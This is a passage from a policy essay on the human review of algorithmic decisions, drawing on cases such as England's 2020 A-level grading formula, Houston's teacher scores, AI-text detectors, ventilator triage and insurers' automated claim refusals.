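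A reviewer can also greatly improve a system and still leave it unfit for use. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites an audit which found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. The reviewers may not have caused all of that difference, since the cases they reviewed may have differed from the others, and even with their review almost half of the accusations were wrong.

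### What the person is for

All of this evidence concerns people whose job is to correct mistakes. Crootof and colleagues list eight other reasons for putting a person into an automated process. The person may be there to take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, show respect to the people affected, answer for the result, slow things down, link the system to its users, or protect jobs. The person may also be a token, there to show that somebody has done something about the risks. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in these posts are tokens.

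Legislatures rarely specify which of these purposes they want a person to serve, although each requires something different. A person added to slow down share trading only has to be slow. A person who explains a refusal to a claimant must know the reasons for it. Someone who thinks a judge owes a defendant personal attention will not change their mind on learning that judges add errors, because their reason for wanting a judge is not accuracy. Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine, instead of just adding a person.

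### Five conditions for a real review

*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes a warning from the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the "mere presence" of a person does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and the power to do so in the time available.

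The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, collected examples of failed reviews in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). These examples and the experiments suggest five conditions.

The reviewer needs information, ideally from a source other than the software. An officer who sees only the software's score and summary can check whether they agree, but not whether either is accurate.

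The time reviewers need is easy to ignore, even though it is simple to calculate. Suppose an officer has 120 files to review in a six-hour day, and it takes 15 minutes to read one properly. She can read 24, so she has to approve the other 96 more or less unread. Any agency can calculate this before it starts using a system, and a regulator can ask to see the result.

People who are formally allowed to overrule an algorithm may not be able to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that put unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do it. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared questions from their superiors.

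Independence means forming a view before the machine's answer can influence it. The EDPS suggests that, where there is time, reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the output. Independence also means not being swayed by the employer's interests. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some got recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. They were no more inclined to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they tended to put the company's interests first.

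Finally, reviewers must not suffer for disagreeing with the software. An officer who makes a mistake can blame the software if she agreed with it, but not if she overruled it. If disagreeing also means filling in a form, most people will learn to agree. Some extra effort is tolerable, since Allegheny's workers overrode high scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval.

It is harder to tell whether a review that meets these conditions works. Counting how often reviewers disagree with the system is not enough. The EDPS reports that Spanish police accepted 95% of the ratings from VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, and on that basis questions whether the officers were using their own judgement. But if the system is right 95% of the time, officers who reject 5% of its ratings could be catching every mistake or none of them.

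Airports use a better method, in which software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and records whether the screener notices them. A benefit agency could similarly mix invented files into an officer's queue, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a correct one. The share of wrong recommendations she caught would be the formula's *c*, and the share of correct ones she spoiled would be its *s*. With these figures and an audit of the system's error rate, the agency could tell whether her review was reducing mistakes.

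### Who takes the blame

A review that fails may still serve the organisation, because it provides someone to blame. Police in Detroit arrested a man based on a face recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use it.

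The officers were partly to blame, because they could have compared the man with the photograph. The captain of the American destroyer *USS John McCain* had less chance to prevent the accident on his ship. In 2017 he switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to take in. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then spent almost half a billion dollars on a modified version of the same system. Nobody who developed or deployed the system is known to have faced any consequences.

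Crootof and colleagues think a person can legitimately be responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Nearly the same conditions make a review effective. An agency that can't show that its reviewers meet these conditions therefore has no good grounds for claiming that its reviews are effective or that its reviewers are responsible.

### Making the institution justify the system

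Green would shift the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency could use an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, it would have to publish a written justification. Some uses would be off limits however well the system worked. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted:

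| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is not trustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm only if studies show that it helps | People decide alone |
| The algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm decides all or most of it | People decide, with the algorithm only if studies show that it helps |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would first have to test the combination with members of the public, and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. If the plan was approved, the agency would have to keep checking the combination. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

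In Green's scheme, high stakes raise the standard of proof that an algorithm must meet before anyone trusts it, but they aren't decisive on their own. Green doesn't make irreversibility a separate test, although it could also be a reason to raise that standard.

The main weakness is that the agency has to justify the algorithm but not its existing procedure. If officials wrongly refuse one claim in ten and a better system spends two years awaiting approval, claimants face two more years of those refusals, and nobody has to defend them. It would be fairer to make the agency test its existing procedure in the same way and publish both results. This would also show whether people deciding alone should be the default, as they are for Green in three of the four cases.

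### When a person can stand in for a ban

A legislature may worry that software that recommends taking children into care will miss things a social worker would know, such as what the child said yesterday. Requiring a social worker to make the final decision can serve the same purpose as a ban, provided she has that knowledge and can act on it before anyone removes the child. Planting cases with known errors among her real ones can test whether she catches the software's mistakes.

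If the legislature objects to the software, for instance because it treats poverty as a sign of neglect, requiring a human to make the final decision is a poor substitute for a ban. The social worker would still start from a score that shouldn't exist, and her approval would make the score look more legitimate. Green makes a similar point about systems that violate people's rights, and adds that a better reviewer would make such systems harder to get rid of.

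The hardest case is software that makes fewer mistakes than social workers with the same information. Requiring a person to decide would then probably harm more children. A legislature might still require this, because parents should hear the reasons from someone who can respond to them. But a hearing before the decision takes effect could meet much of that need without letting social workers overrule the software on a hunch.

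If requiring a person to make the decision leads to the same outcomes as approving every AI recommendation without review, the requirement only shifts blame to that person. When this happens to a social worker, for example, the director who set her workload should answer for the mistakes instead of her.

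## Decisions about pupils and teachers' professional judgement

Schools use software for both minor and serious decisions. It can choose a nine-year-old's next fractions exercise, mark her essay, or warn that she may drop out at sixteen. In 2020 a formula helped set final school grades across England. Schools are a good test of whether decisions can be sorted by severity and irreversibility, because one child may face nearly the whole range of these decisions before she leaves school.

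### Which school decisions are hard to undo

This table runs from the decisions that seem safest to automate to those that seem least safe:

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | What makes it hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Practice hint | A few wasted minutes | Nothing |
| Homework mark | Disappointment, a misleading report | Very little, since the teacher can mark it again |
| Ability grouping | Easier lessons, lower expectations | The groups drift further apart each term |
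| Misconduct finding | A failed course, a damaged reputation | Job and college applications go out in the meantime |
| Special-needs placement | Months or years without the right help | The child gets older |
| Final examination grade | A lost university place or job | Universities fill their courses within days |
| Admission | A worse school or university, or none | Another pupil has the place |
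| Expulsion | Lost schooling, friends and prospects | The pupil misses exams and may not find another school |

People could reasonably dispute the order. The parents of a disabled child might put special-needs placement at the bottom, and a pupil rejected by one university may be just as happy at another.

The more severe a decision about a pupil is, the harder it usually is to reverse, but ability grouping is an exception. Putting a pupil in the wrong group does little harm at first but gets harder to undo every term. Suppose the top maths group covers ten topics a term and the lower group covers seven. A girl wrongly placed in the lower group is three topics behind at Christmas and could catch up over the holidays. By summer she is nine topics behind, and a teacher who tests her may well conclude that she belongs in the lower group.

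School decisions are also hard to undo because opportunities come on fixed dates. Exams take place in early summer, and universities fill their places in August. A benefit office that loses an appeal can pay arrears, but a school cannot give back a missed year, which is why the expelled pupil who won her case after eighteen months gained so little. A six-month wait also takes up much more of a school career than of a working life.

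An appeal therefore helps only if it ends before the next date that matters. Sometimes a school can arrange this, for example by letting a pupil join the higher group while it checks her test. It can't do so with final exam grades, because universities all over the country act on them at once.

### How England graded its A-levels in 2020

A-levels are the exams that most English pupils take at eighteen to get into university. In March 2020 the government cancelled them because of the pandemic. It told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to award grades anyway and to keep overall results close to those of earlier years.

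Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* explains the method. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and ranked the pupils from best to worst. The exam boards then used a formula to predict how many pupils at each school would get each grade. A simplified version is *P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*), where *P* is the predicted share of pupils who reach a given grade or better, and *c* is the share who did so at that school in past years. The other terms adjust for a stronger or weaker year group. *q* is the share expected from this year's pupils given their exam results at sixteen, *p* is the same figure for past pupils, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results the boards could find.

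Suppose a school has 20 history pupils this year, and 10% of its history pupils got an A or better in past years. Earlier results suggest 12% for the past pupils and 17% for this year's, and the boards have everyone's results. *P* is then 10% plus the difference of 5 percentage points, or 15%, which is three pupils. The three at the top of the teacher's ranking get As. If the teacher had proposed six As, the other three get Bs.

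In a group of this size, the teacher's proposed grades had no effect. The formula set the number of As, and the teacher's ranking determined which pupils got them. A pupil's own earlier results could raise the number of As in her school without raising her own grade.

The formula was unreliable for small groups, so the boards used the teachers' grades where a school had fewer than five pupils in a subject, and combined the two for groups of five to fifteen. Teachers tended to grade generously, so this helped schools with small classes. The regulator's chair, Roger Taylor, said in a statement to Parliament that private schools in particular had benefited (Ofqual, 2020). He argued that standardising grades still reduced private schools' advantage overall.

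Teachers proposed 718,276 A-level grades. The boards lowered 39.1% of them (about 281,000), left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but about 25,000 fell by two or more.

The regulator had good reasons not to simply accept the teachers' grades. The share of A*s, the highest grade, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a pupil with a strict teacher would have lost out.

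Tests on 2019 data suggested that the method would put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of the right result in 51 of 55 subjects. But one grade often decides whether a pupil gets a university place.

People still disagree about whether the method was biased. Carr (2020), in *A level results 2020*, reported that the poorest pupils had lost more than better-off ones. According to Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group*, the adjustments were similar across groups, with better-off pupils losing more at the top grades and poorer pupils losing more lower down. After accounting for pupils' schools and subjects, Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, found no evidence that a poor background made large reductions more likely. But the formula relied on each school's past results, so a comparison that adjusts for the school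 could miss a disadvantage shared by all its pupils.

### Four days in August

Pupils in England got their grades on 13 August, two days after Scotland had withdrawn the results of a similar system. After protests, England followed on 17 August and gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Noden and colleagues found that 68% of candidates had at least one grade raised. For about one in ten, the formula had taken off three or more grades in total across their subjects.

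The regulator had expected some of the results to be badly wrong. Taylor gave Parliament the example of bright pupils at schools with poor past results, a problem that affected about 0.2% of grades. The regulator could not tell in advance which of these grades to change, so it relied on appeals. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* notes that there was little human review of individual grades before they were released, and that young people were making decisions about their lives on the day they received their results.

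Pupils could also sit a real exam in the autumn, which was meant to protect anyone unhappy with a calculated grade. Taylor admitted that this option had largely disappeared, because schools stayed closed for longer than planned and nobody had made sure that universities would hold places for these pupils. By the time an autumn exam could correct a pupil's grade, the pupil would already have lost their university place.

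UCAS (2020), which runs university admissions in Britain, counted 160,000 pupils in England with higher grades after the reversal. About 100,000 of them already had a place at their first choice. Roughly 15,000 who had lost their first choice on the Thursday now met its conditions. Times Higher Education's *U-turn on A-level grades leaves university admissions in disarray* reports that on the morning of the reversal 85,000 applicants had already accepted other places or were still deciding.

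The government removed its cap on student numbers, and a minister asked universities that had no room to offer an alternative course or a place the following year, according to FE Week. By 11 September, UCAS (2020) reported that 87% of the pupils who had belatedly met their first choice's conditions were at that university, their back-up choice or a comparable one, and fewer than 10% had no place. The remedy therefore worked for most of them, though the 87% includes an unknown number who did not get their first choice. Pupils who accepted a deferred place at their chosen university had to start a year late.

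The reversal also introduced mistakes, because the government always chose the higher grade and so corrected only grades that were too low. Teachers' grades for 2020 averaged about half a grade above the grades of earlier years, according to TeachingTimes' *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, so some pupils got grades they would not have earned in an exam. Taylor warned that this would affect the next year's applicants, who would compete for the same opportunities. Nobody can count the mistakes in either set of grades because, as Noden and colleagues point out, nobody can know which grade was closer to what a pupil would have achieved.

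An earlier check might have prevented much of the damage. Teachers submitted their rankings in June. If the exam boards had sent schools provisional grades in July, a school whose best physics student in a decade was about to get a C could have reported it while her university place was still open.

Taylor doubted that a better formula would have made the results much more acceptable. He concluded that people will not trust a process that gives them no chance to affect the result by showing what they can do. BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reports that he later told MPs the "fundamental mistake" was to believe the public would ever accept it. This objection would apply even to an accurate formula, and it doesn't depend on the results being irreversible. Unlike a pupil who writes poor answers in an exam, the pupil ranked fourth in history had done nothing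 to earn a B instead of an A, and no teacher or official had considered whether she deserved the lower grade.

### Predicting who will drop out

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, had far less power over pupils. It used more than 40 facts about each middle school pupil, such as test scores, absences and family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. School staff could look up the results and decide whom to help.

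*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines nearly a decade of records from Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils are at risk of not graduating on time. About 97% of the pupils it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high risk. The system was therefore good at sorting pupils, but most of those it labelled high risk still graduated on time.

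To see whether the high-risk label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for it. These pupils are nearly alike apart from the label, so a difference in graduation between them probably comes from what schools did in response. The label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the plausible range ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so the system may have had no effect.

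One possible reason is that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. Liu and colleagues note that the state gave schools no firm instructions for acting on them and did not systematically record what help pupils got. Without such records, nobody could learn which kind of help worked.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They found that facts about a pupil's school and district predicted dropping out almost as well as those facts combined with data about the pupil. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. By their analysis, the state could have achieved at least as much by sending extra help to struggling schools, without labelling any child. They warn that this may not hold in places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City.

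A good objection to the system is that it labelled thousands of children as likely failures for a benefit that nobody could demonstrate, when the state had a simpler way to help them. Irreversibility gives no reason to object, since a counsellor could easily reverse a mistaken label by ignoring it.

### Houston's teacher scores

Between 2011 and 2015 Houston's school district used software to judge teachers. A private company, SAS, measured how much each teacher's pupils had improved in standardised tests and compared this with the state average. SAS then divided the difference by the difference's margin of error. A result of 1 or more counted as above average, and a result below −2 counted as well below average. For most of the period this score made up half of a teacher's appraisal.

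In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The share of these teachers who left each year rose from about 20% to 25% between 2011 and 2014. The teachers' union sued, and the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas sets out the evidence.

SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could see how it worked. The district never checked the scores. An expert for the teachers, who had much more access to the code than any teacher would get, still couldn't reproduce them. Each teacher's score also depended on other teachers' scores. The district told teachers that if it corrected one person's data, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everybody else's results. So it would not promptly correct even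 a mistake it knew about.

The judge ruled on 4 May 2017 that the teachers' claim to fair procedure could go to trial. The Constitution entitles public employees with protected jobs to an explanation of why they are losing them that is detailed enough for them to show any error, and these teachers had no way to show one. He favored striking down the district's policy of using secret scores for such decisions, without making the company reveal its secrets.

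He rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable for their use to be rational. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", even if they work only slightly. The case therefore depended on whether teachers could check and contest their scores, so a more accurate score would have failed in the same way if they couldn't.

The case was settled in October 2017, before a final judgment. The district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and, according to the AFT, a national teachers' union, to pay $237,000 towards legal costs (Education Week, 2017).

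Humans formally made the final decision to dismiss a teacher in Houston. The school board voted on dismissals, and teachers could have a hearing with a lawyer and witnesses. But the judge thought it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard the score that the district used to define a bad teacher. The union identified twelve members who faced dismissal over low scores, and all of them resigned, retired or moved to other jobs without a hearing. The teachers also alleged that principals had to adjust their own ratings of classroom teaching to match the software. The district denied this, and the dispute never went to trial.

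### Accusations from AI-text detectors

Universities and schools now face a similar problem with software that estimates whether a student's essay came from an AI model. Developers train these detectors on human and machine writing to find patterns that distinguish the two. A detector gives only a score, so the student has no specific evidence to rebut, whereas a teacher can check a plagiarism report by comparing the essay with the source.

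How often detectors are wrong depends heavily on which one a school uses. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam taken by non-native speakers. On average the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as machine-written. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no mistakes on longer passages, while an older open-source one performed badly.

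Even a low error rate produces many false accusations. Vanderbilt University switched off its detector in 2023 after calculating that a 1% rate of false alarms would have affected about 750 of the 75,000 papers its students had submitted the year before. The risk to each student also grows with every essay. If an honest student hands in 40 essays during a degree, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. In reality the alarms are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that misjudges a student's style once will tend to do so again. Fewer students would then face a false accusation, but some would face several.

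The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. It disputed how the figures were presented, and it had stopped using the AI detector in March 2025. The university took about six months to clear one of the accused, a final-year nursing student. Meanwhile, she was applying for graduate jobs with a transcript that listed her results as withheld. She believes this is partly why she did not get a position.

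The quarter of referrals that the university dismissed is a poor guide to how many students were innocent, because some guilty students will have talked their way out of a penalty and some innocent ones will have accepted one to end the matter. Students can also sue, though few can afford to. In early 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear a student it had disciplined over an essay that a detector had marked as AI-written.

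Unlike the detector, a teacher can ask for earlier drafts, look at the document's editing history, or have the student explain the argument aloud. The detector's result may therefore justify a conversation with the student, but not a finding of misconduct. A university could also avoid many of these decisions by having students write more of their assessed work under supervision.

### What teachers know that records leave out

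Professional judgement is a trained and accountable person's assessment of a case that rules alone do not settle. A teacher's judgement draws on months of watching a pupil work. Two pupils may both score 55% in a test, one because she doesn't understand fractions and the other because her father went into hospital that week, and they need different responses. A teacher may also know that a boy can solve problems aloud but can't yet write down the solutions, or that a girl's sudden improvement began when she moved away from a friend.

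Better software could obtain some of this. A tutoring system that talks with a pupil every day may detect how he solves problems, perhaps in more detail than a teacher with thirty children could. But a teacher also learns about a pupil's family and friends without anyone keeping a file. The system's designers would have to collect a great deal of information to match that knowledge, and many parents would object.

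Ofqual relied on teachers' knowledge of their pupils in 2020 because it considered teachers the best judges of how pupils in the same school compared with each other. It trusted them less to predict grades, because research shows that people are better at comparing than at estimating. A teacher knows well which of two pupils is stronger, but has seen too few other schools to know how both compare with pupils across the country.

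### How accurate teachers are

Anna Südkamp and colleagues pooled 75 studies in 2012 and found a correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgements of pupils and the pupils' test results. Teachers therefore know a lot about their pupils' attainment but misjudge many individuals. Teachers do worse at predicting final grades. Gill Wyness found in 2016 that only 16% of British university applicants got the A-level grades their teachers had predicted for their best three subjects, and 75% got lower grades.

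Teachers can be biased as well. In an experiment published in 2020, David Quinn asked about 1,500 American teachers to assess a short piece of writing by a seven-year-old. Some versions mentioned a brother called Dashawn and others a brother called Connor, to suggest that the writer was Black or white. Teachers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to rate the work as up to standard when the brother was Dashawn. The difference disappeared when they used a detailed scoring guide instead of a general impression, a remedy that a school could apply without any AI.

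Trained examiners do not always agree either. In 2018, Ofqual estimated the probability that a candidate would get the grade that the most senior examiner would have given. It was 96% for a maths qualification but 52% for English language and literature. This is partly because maths answers are usually right or wrong, while thoughtful examiners can disagree about an essay, and a one-mark difference near a boundary can change the grade.

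AI marking has to beat this standard, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Owen Henkel and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4, a model from 2023, agreed with human markers on short science and history answers nearly as often as those markers agreed with each other. Essays have proved harder. Researchers at the testing company ETS had GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 American school essays on a scale of one to six. Its marks were about 0.9 points lower than those of human markers on average, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American pupils. Adding the same amount to every mark would correct the overall harshness but not the gap between groups.

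Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones probably mark better. But each new model still needs to be checked for the gap between groups, because higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the gap has closed.

An automated system that marks consistently can also repeat the same error across many pupils' work. In 2025, after a teacher read her pupils' essays and could not see why their scores were so low, Massachusetts found that an automated system had wrongly scored about 1,400 essays in its state tests. The state had the essays rescored, which was possible because they still existed. English pupils in 2020 had no such remedy because they had written no exam answers to mark again.

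For final exams, it would be sensible for an examiner and a model to mark each essay independently. If their marks differed by more than an agreed amount, a senior examiner would decide the mark before results go out. This uses the model's consistency without letting its score influence the examiner, but it would still miss essays that both misjudge in the same way. For homework, a teacher could reasonably let software give the mark, as long as pupils can question it, and spend the time saved talking to those who are stuck.

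### Rules for schools and universities

In education, the high-risk list in the EU's AI Act covers systems that decide on admission, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education someone should get, or watch for cheating during tests. The list does not name expulsion, though a court might treat that as a decision about access to education. It is also unclear whether a university that runs a detector on essays written at home is watching for cheating during a test. The Act therefore might not cover software that helps expel a student, even though it would clearly cover software that marks a minor exam.

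The University of the Basque Country's *AI and high-risk uses* turns the law into eight questions for staff. Staff check, for example, whether the system affects a student's academic path, scores any work even partly, monitors exams, or produces results that they can't explain. They also check whether the AI settles the final decision in practice, and for Houston's dismissals the answer would have been yes. If any answer is yes, staff should not use the system on its own.

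The checklist is easy to use, but it treats very different decisions alike. An automatically marked vocabulary quiz gets a yes because software scores the work, and so does an automated rejection of an applicant. The checklist has no question about how quickly someone could undo a mistake. If staff have to review every quiz, they will have less time to review the rejections.

Teachers' unions put more weight on who holds authority in the classroom. Holmes (2023) wrote *The Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence and Education* for Education International, a federation of unions that represents thirty million education workers. He argues that AI tools can reduce teachers to operating equipment while companies decide what and how pupils learn. He thinks AI may supplement teachers' decisions but should not replace them, and that educators should make the key choices about AI together.

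The unions' argument can be right even though they have an interest in protecting teachers' jobs and standing. A teacher who only supervises software for ten years may no longer be able to spot its mistakes the way the Massachusetts teacher did. The argument is weaker where it treats teachers' decisions as the safe default, given how often teachers misjudge pupils. Holmes also complained of little independent evidence that AI tools worked in schools. The Wisconsin case supports his point, though one could ask unions for similar evidence about the practices they defend.

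Getting Smart's *A Hint is Not a Diploma*, an essay from July 2026, comes closest to sorting decisions by irreversibility. It argues that reversible nudges need only basic monitoring, whereas irreversible judgements require due process, and it divides school AI into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low consequence | Hints, practice exercises, feedback | Light monitoring |
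| Moderate consequence | Placement recommendations, dropout warnings | Checks for bias, notice to teachers, human review |
| High consequence | Graduation, special-needs identification, admission, accusations of cheating | Evidence for that exact use, fairness audits, a real human appeal |

The essay's most useful idea is that evidence that a test suits one use does not show that it suits another. A test good enough to choose the next maths exercise may be far too imprecise to decide whether a child repeats a year, even though the software and the score are the same. A school that buys a practice tool moves up a tier if it later uses the scores to group pupils, even if it installs nothing new.

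The tiers have two weaknesses. Dropout warnings and placement recommendations are in the middle tier because a teacher can override them, but according to the essay, hurried teachers may approve whatever the machine suggests. The top tier also relies on appeal, which came too late in August 2020. For final grades, admissions and expulsions, the review has to happen before anyone acts on the result. A school can safely review homework marks and most ability groupings afterwards, provided it looks at the groupings again each term.

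### Pauses on pupils' use of AI

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted AI, but for a different purpose. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that New York City paused AI use by elementary and middle school pupils for a year, and that Los Angeles stopped all students from using AI tools for the 2026–27 school year while it reviews its policies. Parents, teachers and local groups had campaigned for both measures because they worried about pupils' data and well-being and doubted that the tools improve learning.

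These rules limit what pupils may do with AI, but they do not bar automated decisions about pupils. Even if a pupil may not ask a chatbot for help with an essay, her school could still use software to mark that essay or place her in a group. A district that wanted to protect her from a wrong placement would need a separate rule for its own staff and suppliers.

The pauses might even lead to more automated accusations. Once a school forbids AI, teachers have to decide who has broken the rule, and a detector is the quickest way to check. A district could prevent this by forbidding staff to punish anyone on a detector's score alone.

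## Hospitals, benefit offices and courts

A teacher who doubts a detector's result can ask the student about the essay. Doctors, benefit officials and judges can also check a result they doubt, but their mistakes can leave someone dead, destitute or in prison.

### Withdrawing treatment

When a doctor switches off a ventilator, the patient usually dies, but a doctor who leaves it on can still switch it off next week. Waiting can be very valuable, since some patients who look hopeless just after a cardiac arrest later wake up. Guidelines therefore tell doctors to wait at least three days before predicting how the brain will recover, but doctors don't always do so. In 2016 Jonathan Elmer and colleagues estimated that about 2,300 Americans a year die because doctors withdraw treatment before the third day, and that nearly 1,500 of them might have regained useful function. A hospital system that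 blocked such early withdrawals might save more of these patients than leaving the decision to doctors does.

Letting software decide when to withdraw treatment is harder to defend, partly because of the records it would be trained on. Kyra Becker and colleagues warned in 2001 that predictions about patients with bleeding in the brain can be self-fulfilling. A doctor expects the patient to die and withdraws treatment, and the death then seems to confirm the prediction. A model trained on those records would predict death for similar patients, and testing it on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the error.

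The decision also depends on what the patient would have wanted, since some people would accept a 5% chance of recovery with severe disability and others would refuse it. Doctors usually ask the family, but David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68% of the time. Some ethicists have proposed using software to predict them instead. If it did better than 68%, a daughter who is asked to decide because she knows her father's wishes would have good reason to look at its prediction. She should probably still make the decision, because she can explain what the prediction gets wrong about him, and because many patients want their family to choose even if they might choose badly.

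### Triage

A nurse in an emergency department who ranks a patient too low can correct the mistake by checking on him again in twenty minutes. When ventilators are being rationed, a second check can't correct the mistake if the last one has gone to someone else.

During the Covid pandemic, many American hospitals planned to ration ventilators partly by the SOFA score, which adds up points for how badly six organ systems are failing. Robert Raschke and colleagues tested the score in 2021 on 675 Covid patients who needed ventilators. It scored 0.59 at predicting who would die, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while the patients' age alone scored 0.66. In the same year, Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients. Most of the plans had doctors applying the score, so a rule requiring a person to make the decision would have changed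 little, and testing the score before adopting it would have helped more.

Since 2018, Britain has used a national formula to rank most patients for each available liver by how much longer they would live with it than without it, counting only the next five years. A young adult who might gain forty years gets no credit for the last thirty-five. Surgeons may decline a liver on their patient's behalf, but they normally can't claim one for a patient ranked too low to be offered it.

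### Refusing insurance cover

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary. A patient who can't pay for the care herself goes without it if the insurer refuses in advance, and owes the bill if it refuses afterwards.

ProPublica investigated how Cigna, a large insurer, handled bills for care patients had already received. A program compared each claim with a list of tests approved for each illness, and Cigna's doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches without opening the files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputes this account and says the system speeds up payment. One patient was refused $350 for a blood test that had found a vitamin deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

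Many states already required a doctor to review such refusals, and Cigna had doctors signing them. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) says that software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity; only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so. The software must consider the patient's own history, not just group data, and the regulator may inspect it.

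The law allows insurers to use software to approve requests, which seems sensible. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, private Medicare plans for older Americans approved more than 93% of advance requests between 2019 and 2023. Software could spare most of these patients a wait, and a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money without hurting the patient.

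Seven more states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Washington's took effect in June and Iowa's in July, Alabama's was due to start on 1 October, and the rest start in 2027 or 2028. Most of the seven allow only a qualified person to refuse coverage, though Illinois's law concerns insurers that cut a bill by reclassifying the treatment. The newer laws require reviewers to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, according to the National Law Review, and Fox News reports that Arizona requires "independent medical judgment".

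These laws don't depend on how severe or permanent the harm would be. A $350 blood test gets the same protection as cancer surgery because both call for a clinical judgement. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) points out that the laws don't necessarily cover administrative refusals, such as when a plan excludes a treatment, although a patient could die without that treatment too.

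Nobody has shown that the laws reduce wrongful refusals. Stanford Health Policy says no public data show whether AI makes insurers' decisions better or worse. In 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill requiring insurers to report their refusals in detail, because he thought it duplicated another new law. The California Legislature's *AB 682 (Ortega)* (2025) reports that 72% of appeals to one state regulator in 2023 overturned the refusal. That figure predates SB 1120, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it doesn't measure how many refusals are wrong. Washington's law requires annual reports on refusals made with AI, which may eventually provide better evidence.

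Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, worry about a "toothless human-in-the-loop". They recommend that reviewers handle complex requests without an AI-generated summary of the file or recommendation to refuse. This would save less time, but it would make it harder for a doctor to sign a refusal without reading anything.

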